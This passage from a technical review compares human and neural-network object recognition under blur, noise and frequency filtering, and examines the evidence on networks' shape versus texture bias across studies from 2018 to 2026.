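A wave therefore loses half its height at about $42/\sigma$ cycles per image, which is 14 cycles for a blur of 3 pixels and 6 cycles for a blur of 7. The loss grows smoothly with frequency, so the blur doesn't produce the ripples that Jo and Bengio's abrupt cut-off did.

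The table gives accuracy in percent at one intermediate level of each kind of damage. Each network is a 50-layer residual network that the researchers trained on one kind of image from the same 16 classes.

| Test images | People | Trained on colour photographs | Trained on blurred images | Trained on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, otherwise undamaged | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 86.2 |
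| Blurred ($\sigma$ = 7) | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 | 11.7 |
| High-pass filtered | 48.5 | 18.9 | 11.9 | 78.4 |
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 39.8 | 19.6 |
| Random noise on every pixel | 45.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 9.0 |

The blur lowered people's scores by about 37 points, compared with about 67 for the network trained on ordinary photographs. Since more than half of the network's loss also occurs in people, not all of it can be attributed to the network's failings.

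Jo and Bengio's CIFAR-10 filter kept every wave of up to 11 cycles per image, so its strength falls between those of the 3-pixel and 7-pixel blurs. It should be much gentler than the 7-pixel blur, but the human results still make it hard to assume that people recognize the filtered images almost as well as the originals.

The network trained on blurred images classified 92.6% of them correctly, so a 7-pixel blur leaves nearly all the information needed to choose among the 16 classes. People, given a fifth of a second, used only part of that information. When a network failed on images that still contained enough information to identify the object, Jo and Bengio concluded that it had not learned the concept. By that standard alone, the people in this experiment would not have learned the concepts either. The evidence against the network that people outperformed has to come from the 29-point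 gap between them.

The researchers also tested three well-known networks that others had trained on the full ImageNet collection. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better on low-contrast images and much better on noisy, blurred, high-pass and rotated ones. As the distortions got stronger, the networks' answers narrowed to a few classes, while people's errors stayed spread over all 16. One network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every very noisy image a bottle, and its confidence rose as blur reached the strongest levels.

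### Training on one kind of damage

A network can easily beat people on a distortion it has trained on. The network trained on blurred images scored 92.6% on them. But the skill hardly transferred. That network did worse on high-pass images than the ordinary network (11.9% against 18.9%), and the network trained on high-pass images did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images (11.7% against 21.1%).

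Networks trained on one kind of noise did poorly on another kind that looks much the same to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise correctly classified 10.2% of images with uniform noise, and a network trained on uniform noise correctly classified 6.2% of images with salt-and-pepper noise, which is chance level.

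Geirhos and colleagues then trained one network on eight kinds of image together, including blurred, high-pass, low-contrast and salt-and-pepper ones. It did well on all eight, scoring 91.4% on the blurred images. On uniform noise, which was not in its training, it scored 11.0%, while people scored 45.6%. This is close to the test that Jo and Bengio did not run, and for networks of this design and training it supports their suspicion that robustness gained this way is superficial.

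People had no practice with most of these distortions beyond about ten minutes of warm-up trials, so their results show that broad robustness is possible. Blur is a weaker example than noise because people see blurred objects whenever something is out of focus, far away or at the edge of vision, experience that a network trained on sharp photographs lacks.

### Hiding one frequency band at a time

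Noise can also show which frequencies an observer relies on. If noise in one band of frequencies makes objects hard to recognise, and equally strong noise in another band does not, the observer relies on the first band. Harvey Fletcher developed this technique, called critical band masking, to study hearing. Solomon and Pelli (1994) used it to show that people identify letters through a single narrow band of spatial frequencies, which vision scientists call a channel.

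Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs, with 14 people and 76 networks. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take photographs from the same 16 classes, convert them to greyscale and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add random noise from a single band of frequencies, at one of four strengths. There are seven bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each is one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is double its lowest.
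3. For each band, find the strength of noise that brings the observer's accuracy down to 50%.
4. Convert these limits into sensitivities and fit a bell curve to them across the bands. The width of the curve at half its height is the channel's bandwidth.

The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. This surprised the researchers, because photographs contain features of every size. The network channels ranged from 2.3 octaves for a transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained residual network. A one-octave band might run from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and a six-octave band from 1.75 to 112.

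Networks therefore fail on both low- and high-frequency noise that hardly affects people. Yin and colleagues had already found that added waves cause network errors at most of the frequencies they tested, but they had no human data for comparison.

The size of the difference is less certain, because the bandwidth depends partly on how much noise an observer tolerates overall. On the study's scale, a band scores 0 if even the strongest noise (0.16) leaves accuracy above 50%, and the score rises by one each time the tolerable noise halves. Suppose one observer tolerates noise of 0.08 in the most sensitive band, and twice as much with each octave away from it. The scores are 2 at the peak, 1 an octave away and 0 beyond that, so the channel is about two octaves wide. A second observer who tolerates half as much noise in every band scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and has a channel about three octaves wide,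 even though both observers depend on the same frequencies in the same proportions.

This could matter a lot here, because the pale grey pictures were difficult for the networks even before noise was added. When Subramanian and colleagues left out a standard step that rescales the pixels, only 20 of the 76 networks scored above 50% without noise. They included the step in the main experiment, but a little noise in almost any band will push a network below 50% if it starts only slightly above.

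### The channel, shape bias and adversarial training

Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias, the tendency to classify an image by shape when it combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. People had the narrowest channel and the strongest shape bias.

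This is a correlation across networks that also differ in design, training method and amount of data. Subramanian and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to show whether the channel is a cause.

Subramanian and colleagues have better evidence about adversarial training, because they could compare versions of one network that differed only in how strongly it had been trained against perturbations. Stronger training made the network more resistant to perturbations but widened its channel, taking it further from the human one. The researchers nevertheless suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust, which fits poorly with this result. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes a way to train networks towards the human channel by scrambling the frequencies outside it.

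The wider channel seems to conflict with Krishnamachari and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network far less dependent on high frequencies. But the two tests need not agree, because Krishnamachari and colleagues removed frequencies, while Subramanian and colleagues added noise.

### Removing a band and masking it give different answers

The same distinction applies to people. In a demonstration that readers can try themselves, Subramanian and colleagues put the peak of the human channel at 28 to 56 cycles per image. But people can recognise some objects without that channel. In the 2018 experiment, they still recognised half of the photographs after a blur of 7 pixels, which removes practically everything above 20 cycles per image.

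CIFAR-10 is an even clearer case. Its pictures contain no frequencies above 16 cycles across or down, which is below the human channel for large photographs, yet Ho-Phuoc's students classified about 94% of them correctly.

The channel is therefore the band people rely on when the whole picture is available, but they can do without it. Noise in the channel impairs recognition because people keep using that band even though it now misleads them. When a filter removes the band, it can no longer mislead them, and they use the remaining frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results in people and leave the comparison to future work.

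Jo and Bengio removed some frequencies from images and tested how well networks still recognized them. A wide network channel is good evidence that networks and people use an intact photograph differently, but we can't infer from it how many errors people would make on Jo and Bengio's filtered images.

### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. In the 2018 experiment, each person saw a different selection of images, which made an image-by-image comparison impossible. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues showed the same images to several people. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 observers on 17 sets of altered images and tested 52 networks on the same sets.

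Error consistency measures how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$p_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of the images. With $p_{\text{obs}}$ for the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

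It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they overlap no more than chance would predict.

For example, if two observers each get 80 of 100 images right, each makes 20 errors. They would share 4 of those errors by chance, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they actually share 10, they are both wrong on 10 images and both right on 70, so $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80 and $\kappa$ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. At this accuracy, a $\kappa$ of 0.28 would mean 8 or 9 shared errors, and 0.43 would mean about 11.

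The best of the 52 networks were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The most robust networks had trained on 14 million to 940 million images, compared with about a million in ImageNet.

Some training also transferred better than it had in 2018. Three networks trained on cropped, recoloured and blurred pictures did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images. Ordinary networks trained with the same alterations did equally well, so the improvement came from the alterations rather than the three networks' training method. The failure to transfer is therefore not a fixed property of networks.

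People and networks still made different errors. In a 2023 review of these results, Wichmann and Geirhos put the error consistency between people and even the best networks at about half that between two people. Error consistency between networks was much higher. They also single out low-pass filtering as a distortion on which none of the 52 networks came close to human performance.

That distortion is the closest to Jo and Bengio's radial filter, so the finding supports their general suspicion. However, the finding concerns general-purpose networks. In 2018, the network trained specifically on blurred images had beaten people by more than 40 points.

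### Blurring the network's view

In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues blurred images for the network only, rather than for both the network and people. They compared the network's answers with those people had given to the same images without the extra blur. Their main network was a large version of CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions and classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best.

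Imagen is an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures. The table compares it with people on the 17 sets of altered images from 2021.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images blurred ($\sigma$ = 2.5) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
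| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

Modestly blurring the images gave CLIP, without retraining, the highest error consistency reported up to then and raised its shape bias to the human level. Most other networks also became more like people when their images were blurred, but blurring beyond a certain point reduced error consistency again.

Wolff and colleagues attribute this to human contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint patterns, which varies with viewing time and spatial frequency. With unlimited viewing time, people are most sensitive to middle frequencies. At 200 milliseconds, peak sensitivity shifts towards low frequencies, and the visual system behaves roughly like a low-pass filter. The optics of the eye, the spacing of the light-sensitive cells and the first stages of processing all contribute.

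On this account, a person who glimpses a photograph receives a blurred version of it, while the network gets every pixel. Blurring the network's images makes the two inputs more alike. Two further tests fit the explanation. When the researchers used the human sensitivity curve itself as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur. When they let an optimisation procedure find the filter that would maximise error consistency, it also arrived at a low-pass filter, with a score of 0.38. (They optimised and scored that filter on the same images, so its small lead means little.)

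If people receive little of the finest detail in a brief glimpse, removing it barely affects them, and some of their robustness to mild blur in the earlier tests on photographs comes from the limits of the eye rather than a better grasp of the object. A blur of 7 pixels also weakens much coarser detail, which people see easily. It halves the contrast of waves of 6 cycles per image, or 2 cycles per degree of visual angle at the size the observers saw.

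### Imagen's human-like scores

In 2023 Jaini, Clark and Geirhos found that Imagen, used as a classifier, was more like people than any earlier network in both its errors and its shape bias. Imagen was trained to generate pictures rather than classify them, and they suggested that this might be the cause. That would have mattered to vision science, where researchers have long debated whether the brain recognises an object by matching what it sees against a picture it generates.

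Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen first shrinks each image from 224 to 64 pixels across. A picture that small can't hold waves of more than 32 cycles across or down, so shrinking acts as a low-pass filter. They shrank the input to CLIP, which does not generate images, in the same way. CLIP then exceeded Imagen's error consistency and came close to Imagen's shape bias.

Shrinking the images is therefore enough to produce scores like Imagen's. It is harder to say whether shrinking fully explains Imagen's own scores, because the decisive test would be to run Imagen, or a similar generator, on full-sized images. But the case for a generative cause is now much weaker.

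### Does the blur only make the network less accurate?

Blur might raise error consistency simply by bringing a network's accuracy closer to people's. A network that makes far fewer errors than people can't share most of theirs. CLIP's accuracy began at 78%, and the best blur lowered it to 72%, exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues found that other versions of CLIP also tended to agree best with people when their accuracy matched.

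Pooling all the images gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With accuracies of 78% and 72%, the highest possible $\kappa$ is about 0.84, and with equal accuracies it is 1. CLIP went from 0.28 out of 0.84, or a third of the maximum, to 0.37 out of 1. On this rough estimate, about half of the improvement could come from the better match in accuracy. (The benchmark averages over many separate conditions, so the true share may differ.)

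A high-pass filter serves as a partial control. It also made the network less accurate, but error consistency with people was low, so a loss of accuracy is not enough to make a network's errors resemble people's. The comparison is imperfect because the high-pass filter reduced accuracy much more.

Blurring the images also did little harm to CLIP's accuracy. With most of the detail above about 17 cycles per image removed, CLIP was still as accurate as people on images that had already been altered. The ordinary network in Jo and Bengio's experiment made more than four times as many errors when everything above 11 cycles was removed. That filter was stronger and the pictures were different, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but the results suggest that a large network can classify objects without the fine detail it normally uses.

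### Where networks and people stand now

Blur has become a less informative test for newer networks, because many have trained on billions of web pictures, including blurred ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in such collections. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, one cuts it into bent vertical lines, and one covers it with geometric shapes. The others add stickers, shift slices sideways, or brighten and darken the picture in a checkerboard pattern.

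Li and colleagues tested 58 networks and 19 people on 16 classes. On the mosaics, lines and shifted slices, the best networks and the best people did about equally well, but people beat every network on the strongest version of the lines. On the other three distortions, the best network did far better than the best person. They think the networks probably benefited from background clues.

These results show that networks don't always fail on unfamiliar images that people can handle. They are weaker evidence about the typical network, since each comparison uses the best of 58, and many of the older ones were far behind. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that their makers have since replaced with much stronger ones, also had difficulty with the images.

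As networks became more accurate, their errors did not become more like people's. Error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, the same range as in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks now outperform people by using different strategies.

The 2023 finding about low-pass images is therefore somewhat less convincing now, though no one has directly overturned it. LAION-C has no low-pass test, and Wolff and colleagues average accuracy over all 17 sets in their main comparison. Even if a current network matched people on blurred photographs, it might have trained on many of them, like the network that scored 92.6% in 2018.

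### Viewing time, image size and forced choice

These studies gave people different amounts of time. Observers had 200 milliseconds in the two experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, 2.5 seconds in LAION-C and as long as they liked in the masking study. People make fewer mistakes with more time, so their 49.8% score on blurred photographs underestimates how many they could name. Jo and Bengio claim that objects stay recognisable without specifying a time limit, so a test of their claim should not impose one.

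But a longer look makes errors harder to compare. Wolff and colleagues note that people then move their eyes to fixate on several points, and that more of their remaining mistakes come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand. Such mistakes vary from person to person and provide little evidence about how people see.

The size of the picture on the eye also influences how much a filter affects people. In the laboratory experiments, a photograph covered about 3 degrees of visual angle, like a picture 5 cm wide seen from a metre away. At that size, a wave of 12 cycles per image is 4 cycles per degree, which people see very well. From five times as far away, it would be 20 cycles per degree, where people are much less sensitive, and filtering it out would make little difference to them. Networks have no viewing distance, but for people, any finding that they tolerate a certain filter holds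 only for a certain size of picture on the eye. The people in the masking study worked online, on their own screens and at uncontrolled distances, although their results varied little.

Finally, clicking on one of 16 icons is easier than naming an object. An observer who makes out only a pale shape against the sky can choose "airplane" or "bird" and will often be right. The format also affects the networks, whose 1,000 ImageNet classes have to be reduced to the same 16. The 2018 study added up the probabilities of all the classes in each group, which favors "dog" when a network's probabilities are spread widely, because that group contains more than a hundred classes. LAION-C and the masking study averaged them instead. The 2018 study found that ResNet-152 labeled most images with one kind of damage "dog" or "bird", and reported that the frequency of the classes does not fully explain such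 preferences.

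## Tests that set shape against texture, and how frequency relates to both

Textures and outlines both have coarse and fine parts, so each contains low and high spatial frequencies. Jo and Bengio's low-pass filter therefore removes part of both, and their networks' failure does not by itself show that the networks had learned textures, such as fur and feathers, rather than shapes.

### Why frequency is not texture

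In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the stripes of a nearby zebra might repeat every 32 pixels, or 7 cycles per image, while the hairs of a dog's coat might repeat every 4 pixels, or 56 cycles per image. A filter that keeps only waves of up to 11 cycles per image would erase the hairs but only soften the stripes.

The dog's sharp outline also depends on high frequencies, and the same filter would blur it into a ramp about 20 pixels wide. The filter therefore removes both fine texture and sharp outlines, and leaves coarse texture and coarse shape. A network that fails on the filtered image could have relied on either fine texture or sharp outlines, so Jo and Bengio's result can't show which.

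A network's preference for shape or texture is still related to the frequencies it uses. Subramanian and colleagues cite a study that concluded that sensitivity to natural-looking texture depends mainly on high spatial frequencies, and they found that the properties of a network's frequency channel correlate with its shape bias. But a preference for texture isn't simply a preference for high frequencies. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 used high frequencies much less than low and middle ones, even though such networks have a reputation for classifying by texture.

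### Cue-conflict images

To test whether a network relies on shape or texture, researchers have to separate the two. Silhouettes and line drawings have shape but almost no texture, and networks recognise far fewer of them than people do. This is weak evidence that networks rely on texture, because they also do badly on many other kinds of image they weren't trained on.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore made images that look more like photographs but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday classes. The textures were patches of skin or fur for animals and, for objects such as bottles, pictures of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the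 main test classified every source picture correctly.

The researchers then combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's responses match those to the cat in content and those to the elephant skin in style. Style here means which of the network's filters tend to respond together, averaged over the whole picture, so it doesn't include where anything is. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images.

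The nine experiments involved 97 people, ten of whom took the main cue-conflict test. That test followed the procedure of the group's earlier experiment on distorted photographs, and its instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The researchers counted only answers that matched the image's shape or texture, and defined shape bias as the share of these that matched the shape. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

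In a control experiment, the researchers told another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. They still showed a substantial shape bias.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks preferred texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. They tested networks that use only evidence from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. With patches 9 pixels wide, the network had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

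The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network limited to 9-pixel patches scored only 10.0% on these images, even after training on them. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0% after the same training, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so its original preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

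The repainted-image network did worse on blurred images than the ordinary one, though it should have done better if failure on such images were a sign of reliance on texture. Low-pass filtering was the only distortion in the researchers' own set on which it was more fragile. The same contrast appeared on ImageNet-C, the collection of damaged photographs. The table gives error scores, where lower is better.

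| Training images | Random noise | Out-of-focus blur | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| Repainted | 71.2 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Both | 66.2 | 69.6 | 80.5 |

The repainted-image network was also less accurate on undamaged photographs (60.2% against 76.1%), which probably explains part of its trouble with blur, though it still did better on noise. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an excess of high frequencies and that the network had learned to rely on sharp edges. Training on both kinds of image removed the weakness, so a network can have a strong shape bias without being fragile to blur, even though the one trained only on repainted images had both.

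*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) provides similar evidence. It trained a network on edge maps, which are drawings of the edges in a photograph. The network had a stronger shape bias than networks trained on ordinary or repainted images, and its first-layer filters resembled edge detectors. It recognized shape from the sharp detail that a low-pass filter removes.

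Blurring the input can nevertheless increase shape bias, as it did for Wolff and colleagues' CLIP model. A moderate blur probably destroys more of the texture in a cue-conflict image than of its overall shape. A network that relies on fine edges to recognise shapes can therefore still classify more of these images by shape when they are blurred.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, studied 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They measured each network's shape bias with the cue-conflict images, and its reliance on low and high frequencies by comparing its accuracy on low-pass and high-pass images with its accuracy on the originals. Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. To the researchers' surprise, networks that relied more on high frequencies tended to generalise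 better. Neither property was enough to predict how well a network would handle every kind of new image.

### Local edges and global shape

An object's shape includes its small features, such as the curve of a cup's handle, and their overall arrangement. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, asked whether networks use the small features or their arrangement.

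Researchers took six black silhouettes that VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, had classified correctly, and altered them in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, so that a camel was no longer camel-shaped but most of its edges were intact. In the other they kept the overall shape but gave the outline small jagged teeth. People saw each silhouette for one second and wrote down what they thought it was.

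| Silhouettes | People correct | VGG-19 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Jagged outline | 92% | 0 of 6 |

With unlimited time, people recognised 37% of the rearranged objects and 97% of the jagged ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that networks use local edges but have no access to global shape.

The reversal is striking, but the scoring favoured the network. The network was marked correct if the right label was among its top five out of 1,000, while people had to give a single name. The network still gave the correct label about twice as much probability when the silhouettes were intact as when their parts were rearranged. The test used only one network and six pictures.

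The jagged outlines are useful for separating frequency from texture. Small teeth alter the fine detail of the outline and barely change the low frequencies, and a black silhouette has no surface texture to begin with. VGG-19's failure on these pictures is therefore a failure on high frequencies that belong to the shape. (Its guesses included poodles and Scottish terriers, so it may have responded to the teeth as it would to curly fur.)

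In an earlier experiment, Baker and colleagues filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the group, reports that the networks classified by texture when the two cues conflicted, but the original results were much closer to even. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for five pictures and the texture for four, and the network gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 of the 40. The shape label got the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

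Baker and colleagues also describe a "latency problem". A network that classifies an image by its texture might still have information about shape that the texture outweighs. Testing for this requires looking inside the network.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the hidden layers of networks trained on ImageNet contain shape information. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape in a cue-conflict image from one layer's activity. Using the last convolutional layer, the classifier was correct on 77.9% of images for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% by chance. Yet the networks' own answers matched the shape less than a fifth of the time.

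The networks thus contained much more information about shape than their answers reflected, and part of it was lost in the final layers. A network's answers are therefore an unreliable guide to what it has learned. The result doesn't show that the networks represented global shape, because the simple classifier could have used local edges.

Convolutional networks can also easily learn to classify by shape. Hermann and colleagues trained some on large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that the shape and the texture were both letters, at different sizes. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

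The researchers traced much of the preference for texture to how the training photographs were altered. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of it, which often removes the object's overall shape and leaves its texture. The table shows how ResNet-50 changed as they added alterations that make texture less reliable. Each row includes the alterations in the rows above it, and the two middle columns give the share of all cue-conflict images on which the network's answer matched each cue.

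| Training | Shape bias | Matches shape | Matches texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Replacing convolution with attention, which lets a network weigh information from different positions, lowered shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. Changing the training task had a moderate effect, but changing the pictures had a larger one. These results support the conclusion from the repainted-photograph experiment that the preference for texture is mostly learned. They also show that this preference helps somewhat on ImageNet, since the network lost more than five points of accuracy on ordinary photographs as its shape bias rose.

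### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture point to different classes. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always point to the same class, so a network's behaviour in a conflict may reveal little about what it needs to classify ordinary photographs.

Suppose a network scores each class and picks the one with the most points. In a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 3 points to "cat", the fur adds 4, and no other class gets more than 2. If we replace the fur with an elephant's skin, "elephant" wins by 4 points to 3. The network will classify all such conflicting images by texture, so its shape bias is zero. But if we remove the fur from an ordinary photograph, "cat" still wins by 3 points to 2. The network therefore always prefers texture when it conflicts with shape, but doesn't rely on texture, in the sense that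 removing it doesn't reduce accuracy.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the field had confused the two. They also find three flaws in the original cue-conflict test:

- The texture images contain more than texture. A "chair" texture made of many chairs also has the colours and local shapes of chairs.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contains more evidence for the texture's class.
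- People answered by clicking on icons that show silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Data from Geirhos and colleagues lend some support to the second point. In another control experiment, they cut each texture to the outline of an object and left the background white, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Baker and colleagues used the same kind of pictures when they found a nearly even result. The point about icons is plausible, but no study has yet repeated the test with the same images and different buttons.

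### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by suppressing one kind of information in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 classes and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
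- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges.
- **Colour:** convert the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the same pictures after seeing each for 200 milliseconds, this time by choosing from a list of class names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

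| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

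The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in bias towards texture, and that the older ones rely heavily on local shape. With better training, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, but some other networks with modern training, such as EfficientNet, still relied on local shape just as heavily.

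A ResNet-50 had classified the 800 photographs with high confidence, so they could have been unusual. But the result held across the whole ImageNet test set, where the 6-by-6 shuffle impaired recognition more than the loss of texture did for 88% of the 1,000 classes. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, whose recognition depended little on local shape.

The evidence for a gap between people and the newer networks is weaker. The researchers counted a network as correct only if it gave the right class more than half of the total probability, while people just picked a class or clicked "not clear". When the researchers accepted each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 rose from 28% to 36% and ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, which nearly closes the gap between ConvNeXtV2 and people.

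Besides removing local shape, shuffling destroys the global shape even more thoroughly than the 3-by-3 grid does, breaks up coarse textures and adds false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the networks, and that modern training may include alterations similar to shuffling. A network that needed only fine texture should have coped with the shuffled pieces, so the 28% is good evidence against a purely texture-based account, but weaker evidence that the network needed local shape in particular.

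People did not rely on shape alone in these tests either. They could name three quarters of the photographs after the pieces were shuffled in a 6-by-6 grid, but only a quarter of Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes. The tasks differed, but the obvious difference between the pictures is that the photographs kept their colours and textures.

The bilateral filter illustrates the difference between frequency and texture. Burgert and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Gaussian blur, using the share of an image's power above 11 cycles per image as one measure of texture. The bilateral filter halved that share, and the blur cut it by about 70%. Brightness changes in the filtered image had a correlation with those in the original of 0.86 after the bilateral filter and 0.58 after the blur. Both remove high frequencies, but the bilateral filter preserves many of those that belong to outlines.

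### Matching the damage

With the suppression method, there is also no obvious way to tell whether a given amount of shuffling is as severe as a given amount of smoothing. If shuffling destroys more of what makes a dog look like a dog, it will reduce accuracy more than smoothing does, even in a network that relies on shape and texture equally.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each picture by the strength of its detail at different sizes, in each of 21 regions, and find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 classes in undamaged pictures. They then calculate how well separated the classes are:

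$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{damaged}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

$S_B$ measures how far apart the class averages are, and $S_W$ measures how widely the pictures in each class scatter around the class average. If damage lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly instead of cutting it up. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blur than after distortion. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, which is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

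But most of the reversal seems to come from the new ways of damaging the pictures rather than from the matching. At the one unmatched setting the researchers report in detail, four of the five networks already did worse on blur than on distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blur and 72% after distortion.

Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture, because it softens outlines. A network that relied on sharp local edges, as Burgert and colleagues believe networks do, would fail on blurred pictures too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these networks need fine detail than that they need texture.

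The researchers fitted the scale to the same 800 pictures on which they measured the clean separation, using up to 512 measurements per picture. With that many measurements, a fit could partly separate the pictures even if their labels were random, so some of the lost separation may never have reflected information about the classes. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but the researchers limit their conclusions to the distortions, networks, pictures and measurements they used.

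### How the scoring affects shape bias

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in the cue-conflict images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73) but poorly about the textures (0.29).

This makes the 96% figure for people harder to interpret. If they often couldn't tell what a texture was meant to be, they could hardly answer with its class, so their shape score would be high whatever they preferred.

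The score also doesn't measure how often an observer recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can therefore rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures. Hermann and colleagues reported both shares, and their networks' shape answers more than tripled, so worse texture recognition alone can't explain their results.

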